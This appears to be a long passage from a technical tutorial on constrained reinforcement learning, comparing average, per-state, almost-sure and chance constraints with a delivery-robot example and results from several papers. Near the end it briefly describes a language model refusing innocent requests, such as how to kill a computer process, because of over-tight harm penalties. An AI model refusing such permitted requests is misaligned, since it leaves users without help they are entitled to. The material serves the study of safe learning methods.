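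Testing one starting state can take few runs. If the true collision probability from B were 0.1 or more, the probability of 29 independent runs without a collision would be at most 0.9²⁹ = 0.047. So after 29 collision-free runs from B, the firm can conclude with 95% confidence that the collision probability there is below 0.1. The number of collision-free runs needed at this confidence level is about 3 divided by the limit, so a limit of 0.001 requires about 3,000.

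The test almost always rejects the robot's best policy, which would get through 29 runs on B without a collision only 0.3% of the time. It also rejects many acceptable policies. One with a true collision rate of 0.05 from B has only a 23% chance of 29 clean runs. With 100 runs the firm can allow up to four collisions and draw the same conclusion, which raises that chance to 44%. The firm has to fix the number of runs in advance, because a tester who keeps going until the results look good will eventually pass almost any policy.

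Testing many starts requires more runs from each. If a firm tests 50 streets with 29 runs each, and every street has a true violation rate of 0.1, about two will pass by chance. To be 95% confident that every street that passes has a rate below 0.1, the firm needs 66 clean runs per street, or 3,300 in total.

The testers also have to start the robot on the rare streets deliberately. If 1% of deliveries start on a street, getting 29 runs there would take about 2,900 ordinary deliveries. The average constraint restrains the robot least from these rare starts. Listing the starts can be the hardest part, particularly for a language model, where each prompt is a start. If a street fails its test and a better policy exists, the firm can impose the budget on that street separately.

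## Imposing the constraint in every state where it can be met

If the firm imposes the budget of 0.1 on each street separately, the robot behaves as it did when it replanned on B with the original budget. It drives fast on B with probability 0.25 and earns 7.75 on average instead of 8.35. It still randomises because the constraint on each street averages over the traffic and the robot's random choices, but no longer over the streets.

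A stricter firm could apply the limit to every action the robot might take, whichever way the coin lands. Fast driving on B then breaks the limit, and the reward falls to 7. If the firm allows no collisions, the robot has to drive slowly everywhere and earns 5.

| Requirement | Best policy | Reward | Collision probability on A | Collision probability on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fast everywhere | 10 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
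| At most 0.1, averaged over streets | fast on A, fast on B with probability 0.45 | 8.35 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| At most 0.1 on each street | fast on A, fast on B with probability 0.25 | 7.75 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| At most 0.1 for each action | fast on A, slow on B | 7 | 0.02 | 0 |
| No collision ever | slow everywhere | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the average constraint with a limit on each street reduces reward by 15 per collision avoided, and replacing that with a limit on each action reduces it at the same rate. Ruling out collisions altogether reduces reward by 200 per collision avoided, because the only remaining risk is the small one on A.

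### States where no policy can comply

Suppose ice again raises the collision probability of slow driving on B to 0.15. Some policy still meets the average constraint, but none meets the constraint on each street, so a solver given the per-street constraints would return no policy, even for A. The usual remedy is to impose the constraint only on starts in the feasible set and to use a separate rule in all other states, such as minimising the cost, which makes the robot drive slowly on the ice.

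*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the feasible set with a car that can slow by at most 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, it needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, no policy can prevent a collision, but the car would pass a safety check of its present state alone because it hasn't hit anything yet.

The methods below are for agents that have no model and face too many states for dynamic programming to check one by one.

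### One price for each state

A constraint at every start needs a Lagrange multiplier λ(*s*) at every start. The agent maximises the average, over starts, of

V(*s*) − λ(*s*) (C(*s*) − *d*),

where C(*s*) is the expected cost from *s*. For the robot on dry roads, λ is 15 on B and 0 on A, where the cost of 0.02 is well below the limit. Under the average constraint, a collision has a price of 15 on both streets, because any risk taken on A uses up budget that B could have used.

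Ma and colleagues also use the multipliers to map the feasible set. A multiplier of zero means the limit doesn't restrict the policy in that state. A positive, finite multiplier means the policy is right at the limit, and one that grows without bound means no policy can meet the limit. Each update raises a state's multiplier in proportion to how far its cost exceeds the limit. On the icy street, the robot always drives slowly once the multiplier passes 24, but its cost is still 0.05 too high, so the multiplier keeps rising.

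Since the state space may be infinite, Ma and colleagues train a neural network that takes a state and returns its multiplier. Other networks estimate future reward and future cost and choose the actions. Training alternates between improving the policy under the current multipliers and adjusting the multipliers to the policy's current costs. To reduce oscillation, they update the multiplier network on a separate, delayed schedule and start training it only when the estimated cost is close to the limit.

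A computed multiplier never reaches infinity, so Ma and colleagues treat a state as infeasible when its multiplier exceeds a threshold, which is 2 in their obstacle tasks. Such a threshold can wrongly rule out a state where the constraint can be met, but only by giving up a lot of reward. The robot's multiplier on dry B is already 15, and it would be 240 if the reward for a fast delivery were 100, although driving slowly would still meet the limit. Minimising the cost alone avoids this error because it ignores the reward.

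Ma and colleagues tested the method on two simulated obstacle courses, with a limit of 10% on the share of unsafe actions, and counted an episode as dangerous if it exceeded the limit. The three methods they compared it with constrain only the average, and two of them use a single multiplier to do so.

| Method | Point-Button: reward | Unsafe actions | Dangerous episodes in 100 | Car-Goal: reward | Unsafe actions | Dangerous episodes in 100 |
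|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

PPO-Lagrangian on Car-Goal shows the problem with averages most clearly. It met the 10% limit overall, yet 47 of its 100 test episodes were dangerous. Feasible Actor-Critic's low counts of dangerous episodes are harder to interpret because its average share of unsafe actions was only about 6%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from staying further below the limit, not from spreading the risk more evenly. Running the rival methods with a 6% limit would have separated the two effects.

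Feasible Actor-Critic also earned the most reward in three tasks where robots had to walk below a speed limit. On a four-legged robot, for example, it earned 2,121, against 2,017 for the next best method. The stricter constraint can't be the reason. When every start is feasible, any policy that meets the limit at each start also meets it on average, so requiring the limit at each start can't raise the best possible reward. A more likely explanation is that Feasible Actor-Critic is built on a different learning algorithm from the other methods.

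### Limiting the worst moment

A budget on the sum of costs suits harms that add up. For a requirement such as "never leave the lane", the worst moment matters more than the total. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describe safety with a number *h*(*s*) that is positive when the state is unsafe, and constrain the highest value it will ever reach. If *s*′ is the state that follows *s* under the policy, this worst future value satisfies

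V_h(*s*) = max{ *h*(*s*), V_h(*s*′) }.

A state belongs to a policy's feasible set if V_h(*s*) is at most zero. Inside the largest feasible set, the agent maximises reward while keeping V_h at or below zero. Outside it, the agent ignores reward and makes the worst violation as small as possible. One policy network can handle both cases because a very large multiplier outside the set makes the reward term negligible. Yu and colleagues cap the multipliers to keep training from diverging, and show that the solution approaches the intended one as the cap rises.

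To make the estimate of V_h converge, the algorithm works with a discounted version:

V_h(*s*) = (1 − γ) *h*(*s*) + γ max{ *h*(*s*), V_h(*s*′) }.

Discounting can make a state look feasible even when a violation is certain, if the violation is far enough away. Suppose *h* is −1 now and will rise to 1 in *k* steps and stay there. The formula gives 2γ^*k* − 1, which is negative at γ = 0.99 once *k* reaches 69.

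Yu and colleagues tested the method on two small problems. In the first, they trained a controller to push a point along a line with limited force while keeping its position and speed between −5 and 5. The learned feasible set closely matched the one from a numerical solver. In the second, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted altitudes. The learned policy followed the circle accurately where it could and never left the permitted band. A method with a single multiplier and another with a fixed penalty earned more reward but left the band.

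The equations assume that an action always has the same result in the same state. This isn't true for the delivery robot, because driving fast on A usually ends well but sometimes doesn't. If V_h covered every possible outcome, it would be positive for driving fast on either street, so the robot would have to drive slowly everywhere and earn 5.

### Chance outcomes and the way back

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to random environments. Its method, RESPO, estimates the probability φ(*s*) that a policy starting in *s* will ever reach an unsafe state. This probability is 1 if *s* is already unsafe and otherwise the average of φ over the possible next states. For the safest policy, φ is 0 on dry B and 0.15 on the icy street.

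RESPO uses the safest policy's φ as a weight. Where φ is 0, the agent maximises reward subject to zero expected cost, and where φ is 1, it only minimises cost. In between, the first objective has a weight of 1 − φ and the second a weight of φ. On the icy street, which falls in this middle range, the expected cost can't be zero, so the multiplier keeps rising until the cost term outweighs the reward. If even the safest policy carried a tiny risk in every state, the same would happen everywhere. The zero-cost constraint is then too strict, and a small positive budget per state makes more sense.

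Ganai and colleagues also fix a flaw in how the earlier method treats states outside the feasible set. An agent that minimises only its worst violation gains nothing by returning to safety once the worst has happened. RESPO instead minimises the discounted sum of violations, so every unsafe step adds to the total.

The discount factor γ has to be high enough for this to work. Suppose an agent can either stay where it is, at a cost of 1 per step forever, or return to safety at a one-time cost of 3. Staying has a discounted cost of 1 / (1 − γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.9, so the agent returns only at γ = 0.9. Ganai and colleagues prove more generally that, in deterministic environments, if some policy can get back to the feasible set, the optimal policy does so too, provided γ is close enough to 1.

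In simulations, RESPO usually earned the highest reward among the safety-constrained methods, with few or no violations. On a button-pressing task, the 2022 method earned slightly more but had over three times as many violations. Feasible Actor-Critic, which Ganai and colleagues ran with a budget of zero, was generally cautious and earned less. In their ablation tests, a method with a single multiplier and a budget of zero earned almost nothing, so setting the average budget to zero works much worse than separating feasible states from infeasible ones.

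### Steadying the prices

A single learned multiplier tends to overshoot, and using a network to set a multiplier for each state makes this worse. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons. When the network raises the multiplier in a dangerous state, it also raises it in similar states that may be safe. And when the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, the network can lose the multiplier it learned there, even though the state is still dangerous.

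Their method, ALaM, makes two changes. The first is a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost. If F(*s*) is the amount by which the cost from *s* exceeds its limit and ρ is the strength of the penalty, the cost is weighted by λ(*s*) + ρF(*s*), or by zero if that is negative. This weight changes as soon as the policy does, before the network has learned anything.

The second change concerns how the network learns. Earlier methods nudged its parameters in the direction that raised prices where costs were too high. ALaM instead computes the price that each state should have next,

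max{ λ(*s*) + ρF(*s*), 0 },

and trains the network to predict it, as in ordinary supervised learning.

On dry street B with ρ = 5, the robot always drives fast when the multiplier is zero. This exceeds the limit by 0.3, so each update adds 1.5 to the multiplier, which reaches 15 after ten updates. With the multiplier alone, fast and slow driving are then equally good, and the robot has no reason to choose the right mixture. With the squared penalty, the effective multiplier is above 15 if the robot drives fast more than 25% of the time and below 15 if it does so less often, so the best choice is exactly 25%.

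Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the policies is optimal. The proof assumes that the network can represent every multiplier exactly, and that reward is concave in the policy and cost is convex. Convexity can fail in longer problems, where action probabilities at different steps multiply together. The proof also assumes that finite optimal multipliers exist, which is false if some starting states are infeasible. ALaM has no separate rule for those states.

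The theory requires zero discounted violations from every starting state. This total can't be negative, so F is never negative and the target for the Lagrange multiplier can never fall. But in the experiments, Zhang and colleagues relax the limit to 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies, and this also allows the multipliers to come down again.

Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight simulated tasks, with agents ranging from a point to a four-legged robot. The agents had to reach goals, press buttons, follow a circle or move fast without breaking a speed limit. Each of the five training runs per task lasted 4 million steps. The seven rival methods included Feasible Actor-Critic's multiplier network, a single multiplier, and two ways of stabilising it. The researchers report learning curves and normalised averages over the last 10% of training, in which ALaM had the best combination of reward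 and cost. The normalisation rescales each task by the best and worst results in the comparison, so it shows the ranking better than the size of the improvement.

In the most informative test, Zhang and colleagues kept the rest of ALaM but updated the multiplier network the older way. Training oscillated more, so the squared penalty alone doesn't explain the improvement. They also mapped the multipliers around obstacles. ALaM's multipliers rose in the area around them as the agent's speed increased, where a faster agent needs more room to brake. Feasible Actor-Critic's network assigned high multipliers almost everywhere at high speed.

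### Building the constraint into the value

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, avoid multipliers altogether. They start from a safety margin *g*(*s*), which is negative in unsafe states. One estimate, Y(*s*, *a*), records the worst future margin under the current policy, with a discount like that of Yu and colleagues. A second estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), combines reward and safety:

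Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) min{ *r*, *g*(*s*) } + γ min{ *r* + E[V(*s*′)], Y(*s*, *a*) },

where V(*s*′) is the best Q available in the next state. The second minimum does most of the work. If an action leads to danger, Y is negative and caps the action's value, however much reward it would earn. If the action is safe and the margin has a large enough scale, the cap has no effect and the agent simply maximises reward. The full version also has an adversary, which sees each action and then picks the most harmful disturbance.

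The two estimates depend on each other, because the policy comes from Q, Y evaluates that policy, and Y then caps Q. Rao and colleagues update Y faster than Q so that Y can adjust to each new policy. They prove that if Q starts close to a set of values that rank safe actions above unsafe ones, it is drawn into that set and, once inside, stays there. With a large enough margin scale, Q then converges to the best reward that any safe policy can earn. The proof doesn't show that Q gets near the set from an arbitrary start, so it doesn't guarantee that training always becomes safe.

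The margin scale has to be at least

(2 − γ) R / ((1 − γ) δ),

where R is the largest reward per step and δ is the smallest safety value that the safe policies reach before scaling. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, the scale is 1,010. If the policies pass ten times closer to danger, it is 10,100. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that large scales can make training numerically unstable, so in practice they set the scale as high as they can by trial.

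The proof also assumes that Y is negative for every action that might leave the set of states where the agent can stay safe. This can fail in random environments, because Y averages over the possible next states. If the delivery robot has a margin of 1 without a collision and −1 after one, fast driving has a Y of about 0.96 on A and 0.2 on B. Both are positive, so Y would classify fast driving as safe on either street. The proof therefore doesn't apply to this robot, and designers would have to check whether the assumption holds for their own systems.

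Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated movement tasks with adversarial disturbances. They compared it with a safety filter, a projection method called PCPO and two methods with a single multiplier. They trained five times on each task and ran 300 test episodes per training run. Each cell below gives the average reward, then the average cost.

| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PCPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
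|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0 | 1,374 / 0 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 | 35 / 1.00 | 506 / 0.60 | 1,000 / 0 |
| Walker | 2,870 / 0 | 973 / 0 | 850 / 0.01 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| Ant, speed limit (v0) | 941 / 0 | 674 / 0.05 | −1,510 / 0.04 | 113 / 0.89 | 1,252 / 0.12 |
| Ant, speed limit (v1) | 941 / 0 | 633 / 0 | −2,916 / 0.38 | 63 / 1.03 | 582 / 0.97 |
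| HalfCheetah, speed limit (v0) | 1,783 / 0 | 986 / 0.01 | 453 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 2,256 / 0.15 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit (v1) | 2,238 / 0 | 1,152 / 0 | 422 / 0 | 2,296 / 0.36 | 1,687 / 0.47 |
| Hopper, speed limit (v0) | 1,056 / 0 | 974 / 0 | 937 / 0.90 | 1,016 / 1.38 | 1,046 / 17.06 |
| Hopper, speed limit (v1) | 1,329 / 0.02 | 1,001 / 0 | 1,039 / 0.01 | 1,274 / 4.11 | 1,027 / 0 |
| Walker, speed limit (v0) | 1,842 / 0.01 | 547 / 0.35 | 640 / 0.22 | 1,583 / 1.56 | 462 / 0.76 |
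| Walker, speed limit (v1) | 2,057 / 0.02 | 576 / 0.21 | 829 / 0.11 | 1,178 / 1.52 | 433 / 0.60 |

JointSAC's average cost was zero to two decimal places on seven tasks and at most 0.03 on the rest. It earned the highest reward on six tasks. On four others, a single-multiplier method earned more reward but had more violations, as is usual because a stricter constraint tends to reduce reward. The safety filter was about as safe as JointSAC on most tasks, so JointSAC's main advantage over it is higher reward, which was nearly three times as high on Hopper.

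PPO-Lagrangian has a cost of 152.87 with a standard deviation of 341 over the five training runs, as one would expect if one run failed badly and the other four had almost no violations. JointSAC still has small costs, although in theory it should have none. Rao and colleagues attribute this kind of gap to the neural networks, which only approximate Q and Y.

### Carrying the remaining budget

For a requirement on every run, a simpler device is available. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the unspent part of the budget to the state. This remaining budget *z* starts at *d*, and after a step with cost *c* it becomes

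(*z* − *c*) / γ.

Dividing by γ accounts for discounting, since later costs count for less and the same budget covers more of them. At γ = 0.99, for example, a budget of 1 grows to 2.73 after 100 steps without a collision, which is enough for two collisions in a row. The agent receives an infinite penalty whenever *z* is negative. This penalty replaces the constraint, leaving an ordinary MDP whose state is the pair (*s*, *z*).

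Under the almost-sure constraint, only the cost so far in the current run matters, not what happens in other possible runs. Because *z* records that cost, dynamic programming works again.

The optimal policy can also be deterministic. If a policy chooses its action at random, every action it might choose must be allowed, because otherwise some runs would break the limit. A random mixture of allowed actions has no higher expected return than the best of them, so the agent can take that one. The policy is deterministic only as a function of the pair (*s*, *z*), however, so the robot may behave differently on the same street when its remaining budget is different.

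Suppose a shift has ten deliveries and the firm allows at most one collision per shift, in every run, with no discounting. After a collision, the robot must drive slowly everywhere and earns 5 per delivery. Before one, it can drive fast, but a collision would lose it the extra reward that fast driving could earn over the rest of the shift. On B, fast driving is worthwhile only if that extra reward is below 6 / 0.4 = 15. Working backwards from the last delivery gives an extra reward of 5, 8.95, 12.07, 14.54 and 16.48 with one to five deliveries still to come. Until it has a collision, the robot therefore always drives fast on A, and on B it drives slowly during the first five deliveries and fast during the last five.

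This policy earns 75.5 per shift. A limit of one collision per shift on average would allow 83.5, and a ban on collisions would allow 50. Under the average limit, the usual policy of driving fast on B with probability 0.45 leads to more than one collision in 26% of shifts.

Under the almost-sure policy, the robots take their risks at the end of the shift, when the unused budget is about to expire. Residents who see robots speeding every evening may object, even though the firm is keeping its promise exactly.

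An anytime constraint requires the running total to stay within the budget at every step. Sootla and colleagues point out that this is the same as limiting the final total when costs are never negative, because the total can't come back down. The two constraints differ for quantities that can recover. A robot that uses 8 units of battery and recharges 5 has a net use of 3, but with a battery of only 5 units it would have stopped partway. The remaining-budget state handles both versions, and the designer only has to decide when to check that *z* isn't negative. Yu and colleagues make the same connection in reverse by setting *h* to minus the remaining budget, which turns their limit on the worst moment into a limit on total cost.

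A learning algorithm can't work with infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite one and prove that the values converge to the right ones as the penalty grows. With any finite penalty, the agent may still gain by breaking the limit. For a single delivery with no collisions allowed, this is the same as the fixed penalty from the first section, and the robot keeps driving fast on A until the penalty reaches 200. The penalty has to be larger when violations are rarer.

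The method is implemented as a wrapper around the environment, so it works with almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm. Because the budget is the starting value of *z*, one policy can work for several budgets. Sootla and colleagues train such a policy by drawing a different starting budget for each episode.

### When the extra state becomes too large

Adding the budget to the state turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, but it can still be hard to solve. Suppose an agent passes *n* items one at a time and takes or leaves each, knowing its reward and cost. If the total cost must stay within a budget, finding the best policy is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Nothing in this example is random, so the difficulty comes from the constraint alone.

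The difficulty lies in the number of values that *z* can take. If the items cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every selection has a different total, so 20 items produce more than a million totals and 50 items produce about 10¹⁵. But when every collision costs 1 and the budget is 10, only 11 values of *z* matter, and dynamic programming is fast. Rounding the costs reduces the number of values but introduces a small error in the budget.

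The same example is easy under an average constraint, because the agent can take an item with probability one half and incur half its cost in expectation. The linear program relies on such fractions. The almost-sure constraint forbids any draw that might end above the budget, so randomising no longer helps.

### Allowing a small chance of failure

Many engineers can't guarantee that nothing will ever go wrong, but want a stronger guarantee than one about the average. They can use a chance constraint, which lets the total cost exceed the budget with probability at most δ. Setting δ = 0 gives the almost-sure constraint.

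For a single delivery, where the only possible failure is a collision, δ = 0.1 gives the average constraint and a reward of 8.35. Smaller values of δ allow rewards between 5 and 8.35, such as 7.6 at δ = 0.05, 7 at δ = 0.01 and 5.2 at δ = 0.001. As with the average constraint, the firm has to decide whether δ applies to all deliveries together or to each street.

Including the remaining budget *z* in the state also turns the chance constraint into an expected-cost constraint on a larger state space. If the agent incurs a cost of 1 the first time *z* becomes negative, and none afterwards, its expected undiscounted cost is the probability of exceeding the budget. The linear program then applies again, as does the earlier result on randomising, so the best policy may need to randomise in one of the extended states.

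This conversion also shows that further costs don't count once a run has exceeded the budget. A delivery robot that has had its second collision of the shift would drive fast everywhere from then on, because the shift has already failed. The chance constraint also doesn't depend on how far a run exceeds the budget. With a budget of zero and δ = 0.01, a policy that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of a thousand satisfies the constraint, while a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in one episode out of ten violates it. Adding an average constraint would limit both problems.

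### Prompts as starting states

In language model training, each prompt is a starting state and the response is what the policy does from there. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applies the constrained formulation to this setting. It trains one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. It then trains the language model to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harm over prompts below a limit, using a single Lagrange multiplier to balance the two.

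This is the expected-cost constraint again, so harmless answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. Offsetting is easier with harm scores than with collisions, because a harmless answer can have a negative score. Suppose the answers to 95 out of 100 prompts score −1 and the other five score 10. The average is −0.45, which satisfies a limit of zero although five answers are clearly harmful. The model could lower its average further by becoming more cautious on the 95 prompts it already answers harmlessly.

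Rectified Policy Optimization (2024) addresses this by counting only harm above the limit. Scores of −1 count as zero, so the average in the example becomes 0.5 and the constraint is not met. Because the excess is never negative, requiring its average to be zero amounts to a separate constraint on every prompt.

The method is convenient because it uses one multiplier for all prompts, but that multiplier can't adjust to how hard each prompt is to answer safely. Nothing lowers it once it has risen, because the average excess can't be negative. A network could set a different multiplier for each prompt. It might also assign high multipliers to innocent requests worded like dangerous ones, which would make a chatbot refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer. A similar problem arose in work before Zhang and colleagues', where the network raised multipliers in safe areas next to obstacles.

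The constraint is stricter if the developer removes the negative scores before averaging over responses rather than after. A language model usually samples its answer, so the same prompt can produce a harmless response one time and a harmful one the next. If the developer averages first, the limit only has to hold on average for each prompt, as it does for the robot that drives fast on B a quarter of the time. If she removes the negative scores first, the limit applies to every response the model might give, so it no longer allows a fraction of the answers to be harmful.

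Most prompts are probably in the feasible set, because the model can usually refuse, just as the robot can drive slowly. But refusing can also do harm. If someone asks what to do after an accidental overdose, a refusal may be one of the worst answers, and a harm score that counts every refusal as safe would be wrong there. All of these guarantees apply to the harm score, not to harm itself, so if the scoring model is wrong on a prompt, the answer can meet the limit and still be dangerous.

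## Learning the policy, and why the guarantee begins only after training

The linear program finds the robot's best policy only if someone supplies the collision probabilities. A firm that has never driven on street B doesn't have them, so its robot has to learn from deliveries. The usual approach is the primal-dual method, which learns the policy (the "primal" part) and the penalty for a collision (the "dual" part) at the same time.

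### The learning loop

The method repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.

2. Estimate from these records how much reward and how much cost each action leads to.

3. Improve the policy on the priced reward *r* − λ*c*, using the current price λ.

4. Compare the measured average cost Ĉ with the budget and update the price to max{ 0, λ + α (Ĉ − *d*) }, where α is a step size.

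The multiplier λ rises when the policy exceeds the budget and falls when the policy stays under it. Kushwaha and colleagues derive the fourth step as gradient descent on g(λ), the upper bound on reward whose minimum equals the constrained optimum. The third step can use almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm. Adding a learned multiplier to PPO, SAC or TD3, three widely used algorithms, gives PPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes relatively few code changes, which helps explain why these methods are common baselines.

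### Why the first policies ignore the budget

Suppose the firm starts with a price of zero, a step size of 10 and batches of 100 deliveries. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that its estimates are exact and that the third step always finds the best policy for the current price.

At a price of zero, the robot drives fast everywhere, with an expected cost of 0.21. This is 0.11 over the budget, so each update raises the price by 1.1 until the robot changes its driving. It won't slow down on B until the price passes 15, which takes 14 updates. By then it has made 1,400 deliveries with about 294 collisions, compared with the 140 the budget allows. The constraint was part of the algorithm from the first delivery, but in all 14 batches the robot drove as it would have without it.

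A multiplier that adjusts more slowly makes this worse. With a step size of 1, the robot takes 137 updates to get to the same point and has about 2,900 collisions along the way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns that the policy violates the constraint if the multiplier adjusts too slowly.

One remedy is to start with a high Lagrange multiplier, but the designer doesn't know in advance that 15 is the right value. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly several algorithms prioritised safety during training. For a Lagrangian method, this meant raising the initial multiplier. Prioritising safety more strongly reduced failures during training, but it also reduced the final reward.

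Another of their experiments shows how early penalties can stop an agent from learning. The agent had to cross a small island to a goal without stepping into the water, and it received a fixed penalty for each failure. After some early failures, it learned to move back and forth between two or three squares near the start. It stayed out of the water but rarely reached the goal.

The robot also can't learn from a high collision penalty how dangerous street B is. Without a model or outside data, it learns the collision probability of 0.4 only by driving fast there and sometimes colliding. Estimating this probability to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 fast drives, of which about 148 end in collisions. If the penalty is high enough to keep the robot slow on B from the start, the robot causes none of these collisions but never learns whether B is dangerous.

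Some algorithms take this risk by design. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, describe an online method that plans with the most favourable model still consistent with the data. Before the robot has driven on B, the data don't rule out that B is free of collisions, so the method would send it down B at full speed. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues accept that the agent violates constraints while it learns, and give this as a reason to keep the number of samples small.

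### Flipping around the right price

After 14 updates the Lagrange multiplier is 15.4, and the robot finally drives slowly on B. Its expected cost drops to 0.01, which is 0.09 under the budget, so the multiplier falls by 0.9 to 14.5. The robot then drives fast on B again, and the multiplier rises to 15.6.

The learner never stops switching between policies. Each update adds 1.1 to the Lagrange multiplier or subtracts 0.9 from it, so the multiplier can stay near 15 only if 45 of every 100 policies are "fast everywhere" and 55 are "fast only on A". The average cost of these policies is then exactly 0.1. But none of them is the best policy, because fast and slow driving are tied even when the multiplier is exactly 15.

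According to a caption in the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues, alternating between updates to the policy and the Lagrange multiplier converges to the solution under strong duality. Strong duality holds for the robot's problem, but the individual policies keep switching while their average converges.

Neural networks usually change more gradually, so the robot's behaviour oscillates smoothly instead of flipping. While the robot drives fast on B too often, the multiplier rises. Once it passes 15, the robot begins to slow down, but the multiplier keeps rising for as long as the robot exceeds the budget. By the time the cost is back at 0.1, the multiplier is well above 15, and the robot starts to drive more slowly than it needs to. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of instability a broadly recognised problem even for methods with a single multiplier.

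### The average policy and the final policy

The average works out because of the update rule. The price starts at zero, and each update adds α times the excess cost, or more if the price would otherwise go negative. After *n* updates, therefore,

average excess cost ≤ λₙ / (α*n*).

As long as the Lagrange multiplier stays bounded, the right side shrinks to zero as *n* grows, whether or not the policies converge. This makes guarantees about averages much easier to prove than guarantees about the final policy. Ding and colleagues object that average guarantees hide oscillation and overshooting in the individual policies, which is a serious drawback in a safety-critical system.

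A firm that relies on such a guarantee has to deploy the average. It can do this by storing all 100 policies and drawing one at random for each delivery, which matches the best policy's expected cost and reward. If it stops training and deploys the last policy, the whole fleet again depends on a single draw, with a 45% chance of "fast everywhere".

Storing 100 large neural networks is inconvenient, so an engineer might try to merge them by averaging their action probabilities in each state. This works for the robot because it makes only one decision per episode, but in longer tasks the merged policy can be unsafe even when the original policies are safe. Suppose one policy always takes street B and drives slowly there, while another never takes B but would drive fast if it did. Neither ever has a collision. The averaged policy takes B half the time and drives fast on half of those trips.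 Driving fast on B causes a collision with probability 0.4, so the averaged policy collides with probability 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The firm would have to average the occupancy measures instead, and then compute the policy from the result.

### Two ways to add up breaches

Theorists often measure learning by its regret, the total shortfall over all the policies that the agent runs. For a constraint, there are two ways to calculate it. If C₁, C₂ and so on are the expected costs of successive policies,

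weak regret = Σ (Cₖ − *d*) and strong regret = Σ max{ Cₖ − *d*, 0 }.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) distinguishes weak regret, which lets a policy that stays under the budget cancel out one that exceeds it, from strong regret, which doesn't.

Of the 100 policies above, 45 exceed the budget by 0.11 each and 55 are under it by 0.09 each. Both totals are 4.95, so the weak regret is zero and the strong regret is 4.95. With 100 deliveries per policy, the 45 policies that exceed the budget cause 495 more collisions than it allows. Another 100 such updates would double the strong regret and leave the weak regret at zero, so even a guarantee of zero weak regret would not rule out these violations.

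Weak regret is still the right measure for some purposes, such as capping total harm, where months with few collisions make up for months with many. The robot met that kind of limit, with about 1,000 collisions in 10,000 deliveries, the number the budget permits. But if the firm promised that every version of its software would stay within the limit, it broke that promise with the 45 versions that exceeded it, even though the other 55 were cautious.

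*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* suggests that practitioners may want strong regret for the constraint and weak regret for the reward. This suits the robot, because earning 10 in 45 batches and 7 in 55 brings in as much money as earning 8.35 in all 100, so the firm has no reason to count the poorer batches as a loss.

Even if strong regret grows more slowly than the number of policies, the last policy may be unsafe. Breaches of any given size become rare, but the firm may happen to stop at a policy that has one. Last-iterate convergence, in which the policies themselves approach an optimal one, rules out breaches of that size once training has gone on long enough.

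### Making the last policy settle

Changing which variable moves faster can stop the flipping. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári simulates an agent with one state and two actions. The first action reduces the reward by one unit, but the agent must take it at least half the time, so the optimal policy takes it with probability 0.5. At update *k*, one variable has step size 1/*k* and the other has step size 1/√*k*, which is 100 times larger after 10,000 updates.

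When the policy was updated more slowly than the Lagrange multiplier, its probability of taking the first action converged to 0.5. When the multiplier was updated more slowly, the policy kept swinging between always and never taking that action, which is also the delivery robot's problem. A slow multiplier gives the policy time to adapt fully to each value, and the fully adapted policy always or never takes the first action. When the policy is slow, the multiplier rises quickly whenever the agent breaks the constraint and falls quickly when the agent has room to spare, which pushes the policy towards the right mixture from both sides.

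Szepesvári writes that nearly all papers on constrained MDPs that use two learning speeds update the Lagrange multiplier at the slower one, and that this "just cannot work". His simulation supports the claim only when the best policy has to randomise. With a budget of 0.01, a deterministic policy is optimal, and any multiplier between 15 and 200 makes the robot drive fast only on A. That uses exactly the budget, so the multiplier stops changing and the policy settles.

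He also acknowledges that the theorem motivating his proposal doesn't strictly apply to this problem, that he hasn't seen a complete analysis, and that even the version that works oscillates and converges slowly.

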